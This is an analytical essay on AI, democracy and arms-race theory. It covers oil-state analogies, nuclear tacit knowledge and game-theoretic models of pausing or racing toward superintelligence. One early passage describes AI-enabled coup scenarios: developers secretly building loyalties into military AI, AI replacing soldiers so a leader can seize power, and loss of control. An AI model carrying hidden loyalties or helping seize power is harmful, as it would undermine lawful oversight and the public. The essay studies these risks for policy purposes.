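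Drago and Laine also cite a finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. They suggest watching for governments whose revenue starts to look like an oil state's, and they give Norway, which gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, as one example. Norway would already fail that test, yet it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world.

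*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes a much faster route. A coup today needs many people to help or at least stand aside. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove that need by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A head of state might then order AI systems loyal to him personally to seize control. A developer might secretly build its own loyalties into systems that the armed forces later buy. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

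Unlike gradual disempowerment, this scenario depends on someone wanting to seize power. It is also easier to guard against, because a government can require military AI to obey the law, let outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties, and buy from several developers. The Anthropic case shows how hard it could be to require obedience to the law, since the fear that Claude might refuse orders helped the department defend the company's exclusion in court. An AI that guards against coups must refuse unlawful orders, but a commander who thinks an order is lawful would see the refusal as a supplier interfering with operations.

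Drago and Laine treat the outcome they describe as the default. But Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, studies a similar breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk (unlikely but very damaging), and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Whether people would resist

The scenarios of gradual decline assume that people will do little to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises them as technologically deterministic. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes many feedback loops that make the problem worse but none that counteract it. In real societies, people interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, which changes how a technology develops. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI in their work. Jedlička expects more of this, since many of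 the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may organise well. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's labour protections and China's one-party control producing different results. Fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

He is right that a smooth decline without serious conflict is unlikely, but his historical examples give less reason to hope that the people resisting would win. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, lost to a government that sent thousands of soldiers against them. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and protests can succeed because police or soldiers refuse to attack them. AI could weaken both kinds of leverage. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while governments still need people, and laws passed then might outlast the bargaining power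 that produced them.

In several countries, political rights survived the end of conscription, which had been one source of citizens' bargaining power. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and neither country narrowed the right to vote afterward. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948 and has been a stable democracy since. Taxes on the rich did fall, however. The top American rate dropped from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. That fits Scheve and Stasavage's argument, although the politics of tax changed for many other reasons in those years.

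These democracies still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. Norway had oil, but it still needed its citizens as workers and conscripts. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a state that needs people for none of these things, and no such state has existed. Qatar is closer than most. Gas pays for much of its government, and foreigners do the great majority of the work, although it has conscripted male citizens since 2014. Its citizens receive generous benefits but have little political power. It held its first legislative election in 2021 and abolished such elections after a referendum in 2024. But Qatar was never a democracy, so we can't infer from its history whether an established democracy would preserve its voters' rights once it no longer needed their work, taxes or military service.

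## The argument that a militarily useful technology cannot be stopped

If AI weakens citizens' hold over their governments, one response is to build the most worrying systems slowly or not at all. The usual objection is that a rival would build them anyway. It rests on four premises, which people seldom state separately:

1. A state gains by building the technology whatever its rivals do.
2. States can't verify or enforce an agreement to abstain.
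3. One holdout is enough to undo everyone else's restraint.
4. Nobody can get rid of knowledge once people have it.

Together, these premises seem to rule out every way of stopping the technology. A state that would gain from it whatever other states do has no reason to abstain alone, and a treaty can't help if its members can cheat undetected. Persuading nearly every state isn't enough if a single one can overtake the rest. Even if every state obeys a ban, the designs survive, and a later government could use them. The first two premises hold only for some weapons, because others endanger their owners or are easy for inspectors to count. People more often take for granted that one holdout is enough to defeat a ban and that knowledge is permanent.

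### Certain to come, or only delayed

The premises can support a strong conclusion or a weak one. The strong conclusion is that some state will build the technology about as soon as it can, whatever anyone does to prevent it. The weak conclusion is that governments can delay the technology but can't prevent it forever.

One case is enough to refute the claim that a militarily useful technology cannot be stopped, but it must be a weapon that several states could have built and expected to be useful, and that they left unbuilt for decades. The evidence that they expected it to be useful must come from what officers and officials wrote at the time. Otherwise, a defender can answer that a weapon nobody built must have been useless, and no case could count against the claim.

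The weak conclusion is much harder to refute, because a weapon that nobody has built in seventy years could still appear next year. Without a date, nobody can test the conclusion, and it gives a government little guidance. A government that accepts it can only delay a technology can still have good reason to try, because a delay of fifty years might outlast the rivalry that made the weapon attractive, and even five years might give engineers time to make a system safer.

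The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture resembles the weak conclusion. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that people will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development continues. If this condition refers to science as a whole, the conjecture implies that people will one day develop even a banned weapon, though possibly thousands of years from now. But the condition could instead refer to work on each capability, which would leave open whether governments can stop that work.

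### Believers in inevitability, and Joy's reply

People with very different aims have held versions of the view that a militarily useful technology cannot be stopped. Miller and Arbatov's *Mad Momentum Redux?* quotes Robert McNamara, who as US defence secretary in 1967 warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons development. He said that once a weapon works well, pressure to buy and deploy it comes from many directions.

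Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army War College's class of 2017, wrote in the college's online journal, War Room, that AI "will be developed without limits". His reasons had more to do with companies than with foreign armies, since he expected superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work) to come from multinational firms whose interests differ from those of the United States. He thought it highly unlikely that the government could suppress the underlying technology, but still wanted a strategy to control its uses as far as possible.

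In a well-known Wired article (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for what he called relinquishment, which means not developing technologies that are too dangerous and not pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious release could spread out of control. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas government laboratories had developed most of the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. Joy rejected two alternatives to relinquishment, defensive shields and escape into space.

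Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He argued that the weapons would have taken enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer not developing them. If he was right, the premise that a state always gains by building a weapon is false for at least one class of weapon. Joy thought inspectors could verify relinquishment, but this would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and scientists willing to report violations.

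The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered that the developments Joy feared are inevitable. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead, so someone can think a technology is inevitable without opposing all rules for it. Joy also thought the breakthrough that would lead to molecular assemblers, machines that build objects molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years. It hasn't happened, although no government banned the research, which shows that the absence of a technology is evidence of restraint only if somebody could have built it.

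### When one holdout is enough

A holdout is most dangerous when many actors could build the technology and any one of them could do great harm with it. Suppose ten states could build a weapon, and each has a 95 percent chance of abstaining for the next decade. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is about 40 percent. That chance is about 10 percent with two such states and about 92 percent with fifty. But if restraint collapses only when at least three states build the weapon, the chance of collapse among the original ten is about 1 percent. Real decisions aren't independent, because one state's programme frightens its neighbours, so the true risk of several holdouts is higher.

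A holdout undoes restraint if it can finish the weapon and gain a large advantage from it before others can respond, but many holdouts can't. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, point out that Iraq had still not solved the problems of making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. South Africa built bombs, but its programme was small and American intelligence could follow it in reasonable detail. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but South Korea and Japan have not built one in the two decades since, partly because the United States promises to defend them.

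The Soviet Union was a much stronger holdout. It secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, yet the United States did not restart its own. This was partly because American officials knew too little about the cheating, and partly because nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack. Other states may therefore keep to a ban despite a powerful holdout if they have another way to protect themselves.

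Few actors could keep developing the most advanced AI if others agreed to stop, because few can match what the largest American companies spend on it. For now, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of them, but more actors will be able to compete if costs keep falling. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 in 2022. On a popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although American private investment in AI was almost twelve times China's in 2024. The best models that anyone can download are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading models.

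These figures show how fast a follower can catch up with a leader that keeps advancing. If the leaders stopped, a holdout would have to make the advances itself. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whom Abiri cites, note that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Falling costs would still bring any fixed level of capability within reach of more actors each year, so a limit that two governments could keep today might need the cooperation of twenty in a decade.

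How much a holdout gains also depends on the type of system. A few thousand autonomous drones give it little advantage against an army with a million ordinary ones, but a state or company that built superintelligence first might leave its rivals no time to respond.

### Whether people can lose knowledge

Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, "can be freely copied" and can't be put back in a box. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, think this is largely wrong about the atomic bomb. Their argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and so pass on in documents. Tacit knowledge is what people haven't written down and perhaps can't, such as how to ride a bicycle.

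In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if designers stop work and train no successors, part of the ability to build a bomb is lost when they die. After a gap of perhaps two generations, a state could not simply copy the bomb from old drawings and would to some extent have to reinvent it.

They drew much of their evidence from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. Physicists understood the basic idea well by the time it opened in 1943. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the design would be easy once the laboratory had the plutonium. A plan from late 1942 provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

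Practical problems accounted for much of the growth. The physicists had expected the armed forces to supply a gun that would fire one piece of fissile material into another, but no existing gun met their requirements for speed, size and weight. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in a gun and largely fizzle. They had to switch to implosion, which uses explosives to compress the plutonium from all sides. In 18 months the laboratory received more than 20,000 explosive castings for tests.

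MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some of which were a million lines long, did not replace human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

Other countries' programmes also suggest that building the bomb required tacit knowledge. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists tried to copy it with Stalin's full support and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb. A lack of tacit knowledge may not explain all of the time either country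 took, because both also had to produce their own plutonium.

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves give three reasons for caution. Anyone rebuilding the bomb would know that it can work, engineers could bring relevant skills from civilian reactors, mining and conventional weapons, and past programmes may have been more elaborate than necessary. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a small group with fissile material could make a crude bomb from readily available equipment. He later put his name to a less alarming analysis that stressed how much experience the work would need, and nobody is known to have tried it.

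Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* gives another reason for caution. It describes an American experiment in the 1960s in which the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a design that experts thought would work. But they never built it, and when they wanted to run a test, experienced designers worked out the result for them. The experiment therefore tested the part of the job that depends least on tacit knowledge.

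MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that countries might uninvent the bomb by accident if they stopped testing and the experienced designers retired. For three decades after the American test of September 1992, the laboratories certified the arsenal without further tests, using much better computers. It is hard to know how good their judgement is without tests. During an earlier pause, from 1958 to 1961, designers grew more confident in their calculations, but a later test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affects some weapons.

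A state could probably rebuild the bomb after a long gap, but it would need years and a large organisation. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a return and gives intelligence agencies time to notice it. This is a good reply to the strong conclusion, but it does not refute the weak one. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, which also involves changes to its materials, its institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

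Stopping a technology may not require forgetting how to build it. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of Project Orion, a plan for a rocket driven by nuclear explosions, which people abandoned but still remember. This is an easy example, since no state feared it would be defeated without such a rocket, but it does show that knowing how to build something doesn't by itself make anyone build it.

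The claim that knowledge is permanent applies better to AI than to nuclear weapons. A trained model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original, even for someone who lacks the skills to train one. Abiri notes that Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023 and soon had many derivatives. He also notes that developers openly released about two-thirds of that year's new foundation models. No government could recall all these models. But a system has to be built before it can be copied, running a model takes chips, and training a better one takes far more chips as well as skilled engineers. Controls on chips could therefore restrict AI, though less fully than controls on fissile material restrict nuclear weapons.

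### Inevitability as a reason not to regulate

The constructivists worry that people stop questioning a technology once they believe it is coming anyway. Legislators who think a limit is impossible likewise have little reason to write one, and the lack of limits then seems to prove them right.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this belief in 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI, which a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the statements by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies promote the country's values by building it. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who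 chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI down.

Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, but he still wanted Congress to act. Less than two months after making the remark, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of the most powerful models. Leach's study is one researcher's interpretation of what people said, and it can't establish that their beliefs caused Congress to hold back.

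Leach argues more convincingly that the industry's case contradicts itself. Companies describe AI as unstoppable but also warn that heavy regulation would stall it. They could reply that AI will advance somewhere regardless, and that regulation threatens only the American lead. This reply assumes there is a rival, which in these debates is nearly always China.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, studied how politicians and companies use the rivalry between the United States and China to argue against safety rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should win first and deal with the risks afterwards. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters warned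 of losing to China, but it did not become law. China's final rules for generative AI, published in July 2023, kept strict controls on content but dropped the draft's general licensing requirement. Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its internal debates are closed to outsiders.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by arriving first exceeds the harm from hasty deployment. China's rapid progress is evidence against a lasting lead, but Abiri accepts that even a year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits. His case that good rules don't slow innovation is weaker, because much of the research on that question concerns environmental regulation.

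The rivalry has also produced export controls on chips, which are among the strictest rules the industry faces. Talk of a race encourages rules that slow a rival country's companies, but it discourages rules that slow a country's own.

Scharre worried that officials in a hurry would cut testing short, and AI developers may add to that pressure. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers use a supposed race with China to justify more risk than safety engineers have traditionally accepted. They contrast these developers with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found formal risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. Starr proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people. His example shows that a country can set explicit safety limits while competing with an armed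 rival, though his limit applied to power stations, not weapons.

### Racing against a rival who was not there

Governments have also raced against rivals who weren't racing. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl described two American cases in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022. In one, many of the scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project did so mainly because they feared a German atomic bomb. In June 1942, however, Hitler decided against an all-out effort because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war. Belfield and Ruhl think the American scientists were right to go ahead in 1942, given how little they knew.

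That defence doesn't apply to the later years. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because the German threat had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, according to Joy's account in Wired, some physicists suggested stopping. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued that the United Nations, then about to form, should know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy suspects the real reason for continuing was momentum, since the first test was close. The war with Japan was another reason. The project had outlived its original purpose, and it also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, because Fuchs gave Moscow the bomb design it produced.

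The second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them to attack first. The Army and Navy disagreed, but officials sidelined their view. In 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four missiles on one site, while the United States had about forty. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American effort hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

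The strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected to treating such errors as typical. His *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974) examined 51 predictions of Soviet forces that two defence secretaries gave Congress after the missile gap. In 49 cases the Soviet Union eventually deployed more than the middle of the predicted range, and in 42 it deployed more than the top. On average, it added at least twice as many missiles as the secretaries had expected.

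Wohlstetter also denied that fear of a rival always leads to more weapons. Although McNamara talked of momentum, he gave the expected growth in Soviet missiles as his reason for not building a large missile defence around American cities.

Wohlstetter was hardly neutral, because he had warned in the 1950s that American forces were vulnerable to a surprise attack. His count is still good evidence that governments can underestimate a rival's strength as well as exaggerate it. But it covers later years, so it doesn't show that the fears of the late 1950s were justified. The Soviet build-up in those later years may have been partly a response to the missiles the United States had built while it believed in the missile gap.

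A rival's effort can be real even when officials exaggerate it. Germany had a nuclear programme in 1942, and the Soviet Union was building missiles in 1961. China's AI industry is also real, and American officials are more likely to misjudge its aims or military uses than its existence. Belfield and Ruhl cite a warning from the AI researcher Missy Cummings that a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so tempt others into costly attempts to match it. Satellite photographs helped correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap because missile sites are visible from orbit, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the models inside it can do.

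## When states gain by racing and when by stopping

A government that judges its rival correctly still has to decide whether to race it. People who argue that nobody can stop a militarily useful technology assume that a state is better off building it whatever its rivals do. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call this a dominant strategy. Whether racing is a dominant strategy depends on what each state stands to win and lose.

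### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

The best-known game with a dominant strategy is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by betraying, whatever the other does, so both betray, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent. Trust doesn't help them, because a suspect who is certain the other will stay silent still gains by betraying.

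In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and to defect if the other defects. The traditional example is two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. Neither wants to abandon the stag while the other stays, but a hunter who expects his partner to leave does better to hunt a hare. Joint cooperation and joint defection are both stable, meaning neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

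The claim that states can't stop racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds this assumption in the popular warning that if we don't build advanced AI, they will. In a trust dilemma, a state races only because it expects its rival to race, so good evidence that the rival has stopped would remove its reason to race.

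Public statements by the heads of AI companies don't show which game the companies are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these answers to suggest that each company would slow down if its rivals did. But the players in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer joint silence to joint betrayal. The test is whether a company would stay paused once its rivals had stopped and it could overtake them.

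### A worked example

Suppose two equally capable states are seeking superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0. If either state races, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of the system, which lowers each state's payoff by C. A state that races always beats one that pauses. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning.

If both states pause, each has an equal chance of eventually winning safely, so each expects 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15C. If both race, each is half as likely to win as a state racing alone but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so each expects 0.425 − 0.15C.

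| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Pause | Race | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Race | Race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.175 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.70 instead of 0.50) or races (0.275 instead of −0.15). In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get 0.275 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused.

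When C is 4, racing against a paused rival brings only 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both pause, so a state that trusts its rival to pause does better to pause too. If the rival races, racing is still the less bad choice. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are now both stable, which makes this a trust dilemma. This happens once C exceeds 2.33, the point where 0.85 − 0.15C equals 0.5. Above that point, the gap between losing and catastrophe is more than 2.33 times the gap between winning and losing.

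A higher C also reduces how much a state must trust its rival before pausing makes sense. At C = 4, pausing is the better choice if the state thinks its rival is at least 63 percent likely to pause, and at C = 10 the threshold falls to 27 percent. But no value of C makes pausing the best reply to a rival that is certain to race, because the rival has already created the danger and pausing only gives up the chance of winning.

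### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

The example belongs to a line of models that goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

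When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Here e is the enmity between teams and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80 percent do. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger. A higher μ also helps, because teams gain less by cutting corners when skill matters more.

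Information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on safety.

In this model a disaster is always worth 0, so with full enmity it is no worse than a rival's victory. That is the same as setting C to 0 in the worked example, which makes racing always better. The model shows how competition can lead careful teams to take risks, but it leaves out the possibility that bitter rivals still consider a disaster much worse than defeat.

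### Four situations

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allowed for that possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Their model has four main variables. The capability gap is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and a state that loses safely still gets 1 − W. The cost of lost control is C, as before. The last variable, σ, is everyone's uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is high, neither a head start nor speeding up guarantees victory.

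The worked example is the case with equal states, W = 1 and almost no uncertainty. The model's formulas give these approximate thresholds for equal states and a 15 percent risk from racing:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C above which pausing is best if the rival pauses | C above which pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near 0 | 2.3 | None |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
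| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the second row, both states race if C is below 1.6, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, which they call Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 8.9, which they call Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever it expects the other to do.

Subversion, the fourth situation, can arise only when one state is ahead. The leader pauses and the weaker state races. Suppose the lead is 0.2, on a scale where racing gains 0.15, and σ is again 0.1. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and has more to fear from an accident. The weaker state races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent.

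The model has an important weakness as an argument for a moratorium, because a state that pauses in it can still win. Pausing therefore resembles very careful development more than a complete halt. Uncertainty favours pausing so strongly because the cautious state might win anyway. A state that had stopped completely could not win, so the thresholds in the last column would not apply to it.

Another way to change the game is to make cutting corners less of an advantage. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of AI that could replace human thinking on most tasks. The first to succeed gets A, the second gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If x is the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when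 (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When a cautious country always loses, the shared loss c must exceed half the gap between A and B to end the dilemma. If a cautious country would still win 30 percent of the time, c only has to exceed a fifth of the gap. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that adding cumulative risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation.

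### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. It argues, for three reasons, that these same beliefs imply that a race would be extremely dangerous.

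The first danger is that a rival that expected to be at another state's mercy might start a war by attacking that state's data centres and chip factories before the project finished. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because the project would need so much power and equipment that it would be hard to hide. The rival could keep pace if its spies succeeded, but would have more reason to attack if they failed.

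The second is loss of control. An AI able to defeat any army would also be the most dangerous to lose control of. Its abilities would probably have to improve very rapidly to gain a decisive lead before others could catch up, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, the few people in command of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

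Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This supports their claim that checks on an agreement needn't be perfect, but the low threshold depends on the invented gap between 10 and 2.

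The argument is strongest against someone who expects AI to bring a sudden, decisive advantage. It is weaker against someone who expects steady gains in wealth and military power, because a rival would then have less reason to attack and developers would have more time to correct mistakes. The prospect of concentrated power may also fail to deter the people who decide, since a president or party leader who expected to command the system might see that power as a benefit.

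### Rivals who can watch each other

Real competitors can also change their pace as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and is possible only when the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies is for both companies to race. When the risk is moderate, keeping pace with safety is also an equilibrium, and when it is high, racing no longer is one. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour the slower course.

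These companies care only about profit, so the result doesn't depend on public spirit. Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They found that restraint is harder to sustain if a company can temporarily hide its newest capabilities, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger, because the information is of a different kind. Learning how strong a rival is can tempt a team to cut corners, whereas learning that a rival has slowed gives a company a reason to slow too. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh found that if news of a stop travels too slowly, both companies may continue until disaster. But faster news can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

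### Preventive war and promises of restraint

The risk of attack can change the payoffs even when the risk of an accident is modest. In the worked example with C = 1, a state gains 0.20 more by racing alone than by joining a pause. A 10 percent chance of a war in which the racing state lost more than 2 would remove that gain. A threat of war could therefore stabilise a pause, but it could also cause the war if one side misread the other.

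James Fearon doubts that AI would give any state a victory that would justify such an attack. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them in flight. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance, while the defender could add decoys and hide weapons. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

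If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race keeps its independence and the winner's advantage is smaller. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0 in the worked example, a joint pause becomes stable at C = 1.33 instead of 2.33. His argument also weakens the case for preventive war, which reduces one of the dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*.

Leaders might attack, though, because they expect a decisive breakthrough, even if none is possible, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection. He also notes that war would require deterrence to fail, and that China might prefer to let American companies go first and copy their work. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about each side's progress, so a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because speed encourages developers to neglect safety.

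Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose that the United States reduce the danger of attack by credibly promising not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made that easy. Such a promise is hard to believe. The penalty for breaking it may seem large today but be trivial to a state that AI has made overwhelmingly powerful, and a government with peaceful intentions may change its mind or lose office.

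A government can't prove its good faith by spending money, because an aggressive government would also pay to avoid an attack, and it expects to gain even more from reaching superintelligence unharmed than a peaceful one would. Public promises are somewhat better, because breaking them damages a government's reputation, but a state that dominated the world might not care. The United States could instead put assets in escrow that it would lose if it broke its word. It could also build AI systems that refuse to help destroy another country, though nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable, and a rival would have trouble confirming them.

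Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure of the threat. Suppose a government sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy that government's country. The overall chance of destruction is 12.5 percent. If diplomacy and other measures reduced the chance of the United States using its advantage this way to 20 percent, the overall chance would fall to 5 percent, which might be low enough to prevent an attack.

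Reassuring a rival could slow the race, because a rival that is less afraid of defeat has less reason to race. It could also speed the race up, because the United States can race more safely when it has less fear of attack. Patell and Guest propose restraint as a way to avoid war, and a government could adopt it while still building AI as fast as possible.

### Perceived risk and guessed payoffs

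Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on the risk they perceive, and argue that the perceived danger of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes a 2025 poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. They also cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In September 2026, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

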